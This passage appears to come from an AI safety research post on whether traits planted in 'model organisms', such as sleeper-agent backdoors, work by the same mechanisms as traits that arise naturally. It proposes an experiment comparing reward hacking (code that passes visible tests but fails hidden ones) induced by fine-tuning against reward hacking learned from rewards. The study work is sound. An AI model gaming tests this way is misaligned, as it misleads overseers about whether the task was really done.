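The main argument against model organisms is that a trait may work by a different mechanism when it has a different cause. This is a real possibility on the evidence so far, since the sleeper-agent probe failed on the RLHF model and quirks were harder to read when they arose within ordinary training data. But neither result shows that the mechanisms differ. The first comparison changed the task as well as the origin of the trait, and the second measured how easy a quirk is to find, which can vary even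 if the model produces it in the same way.

A better experiment would produce one trait in two ways, starting from the same model. Suppose the trait is writing programs that pass the tests the model can see but fail the real task. Researchers could fine-tune some copies on examples of such programs. They could train other copies on a broad range of tasks, rewarding them for passing the visible tests, until some started to cheat without having seen examples. Hidden tests would identify the bad programs in both groups, providing the ground truth that natural cases usually lack. The researchers would need to use several seeds for each method and compare copies that cheat at similar rates.

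The researchers could then take a direction from a copy with the inserted trait and remove it from a copy that learned to cheat from rewards. For comparison, they would also remove a direction taken from another copy trained with rewards. If both directions reduced cheating about equally without making the model worse at honest programming, the inserted trait would be a good stand-in for the one that arose from rewards. If the first direction worked only on other copies with the inserted trait, while the second worked on copies trained with rewards, that would be strong evidence that the cause of the trait affects its mechanism. If neither worked on the copies trained with rewards, the result would be inconclusive, because those copies might differ from each other or might not represent cheating in a single direction.

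Until someone has run such a comparison for a given trait, a method's failure on an organism is more informative than its success. If a method can't find a trait that researchers planted, and they have checked that fine-tuning did not damage the organism, they have little reason to trust it on a trait that nobody planted. If it does find the planted trait, they still have to test it on a model that acquired the trait another way.
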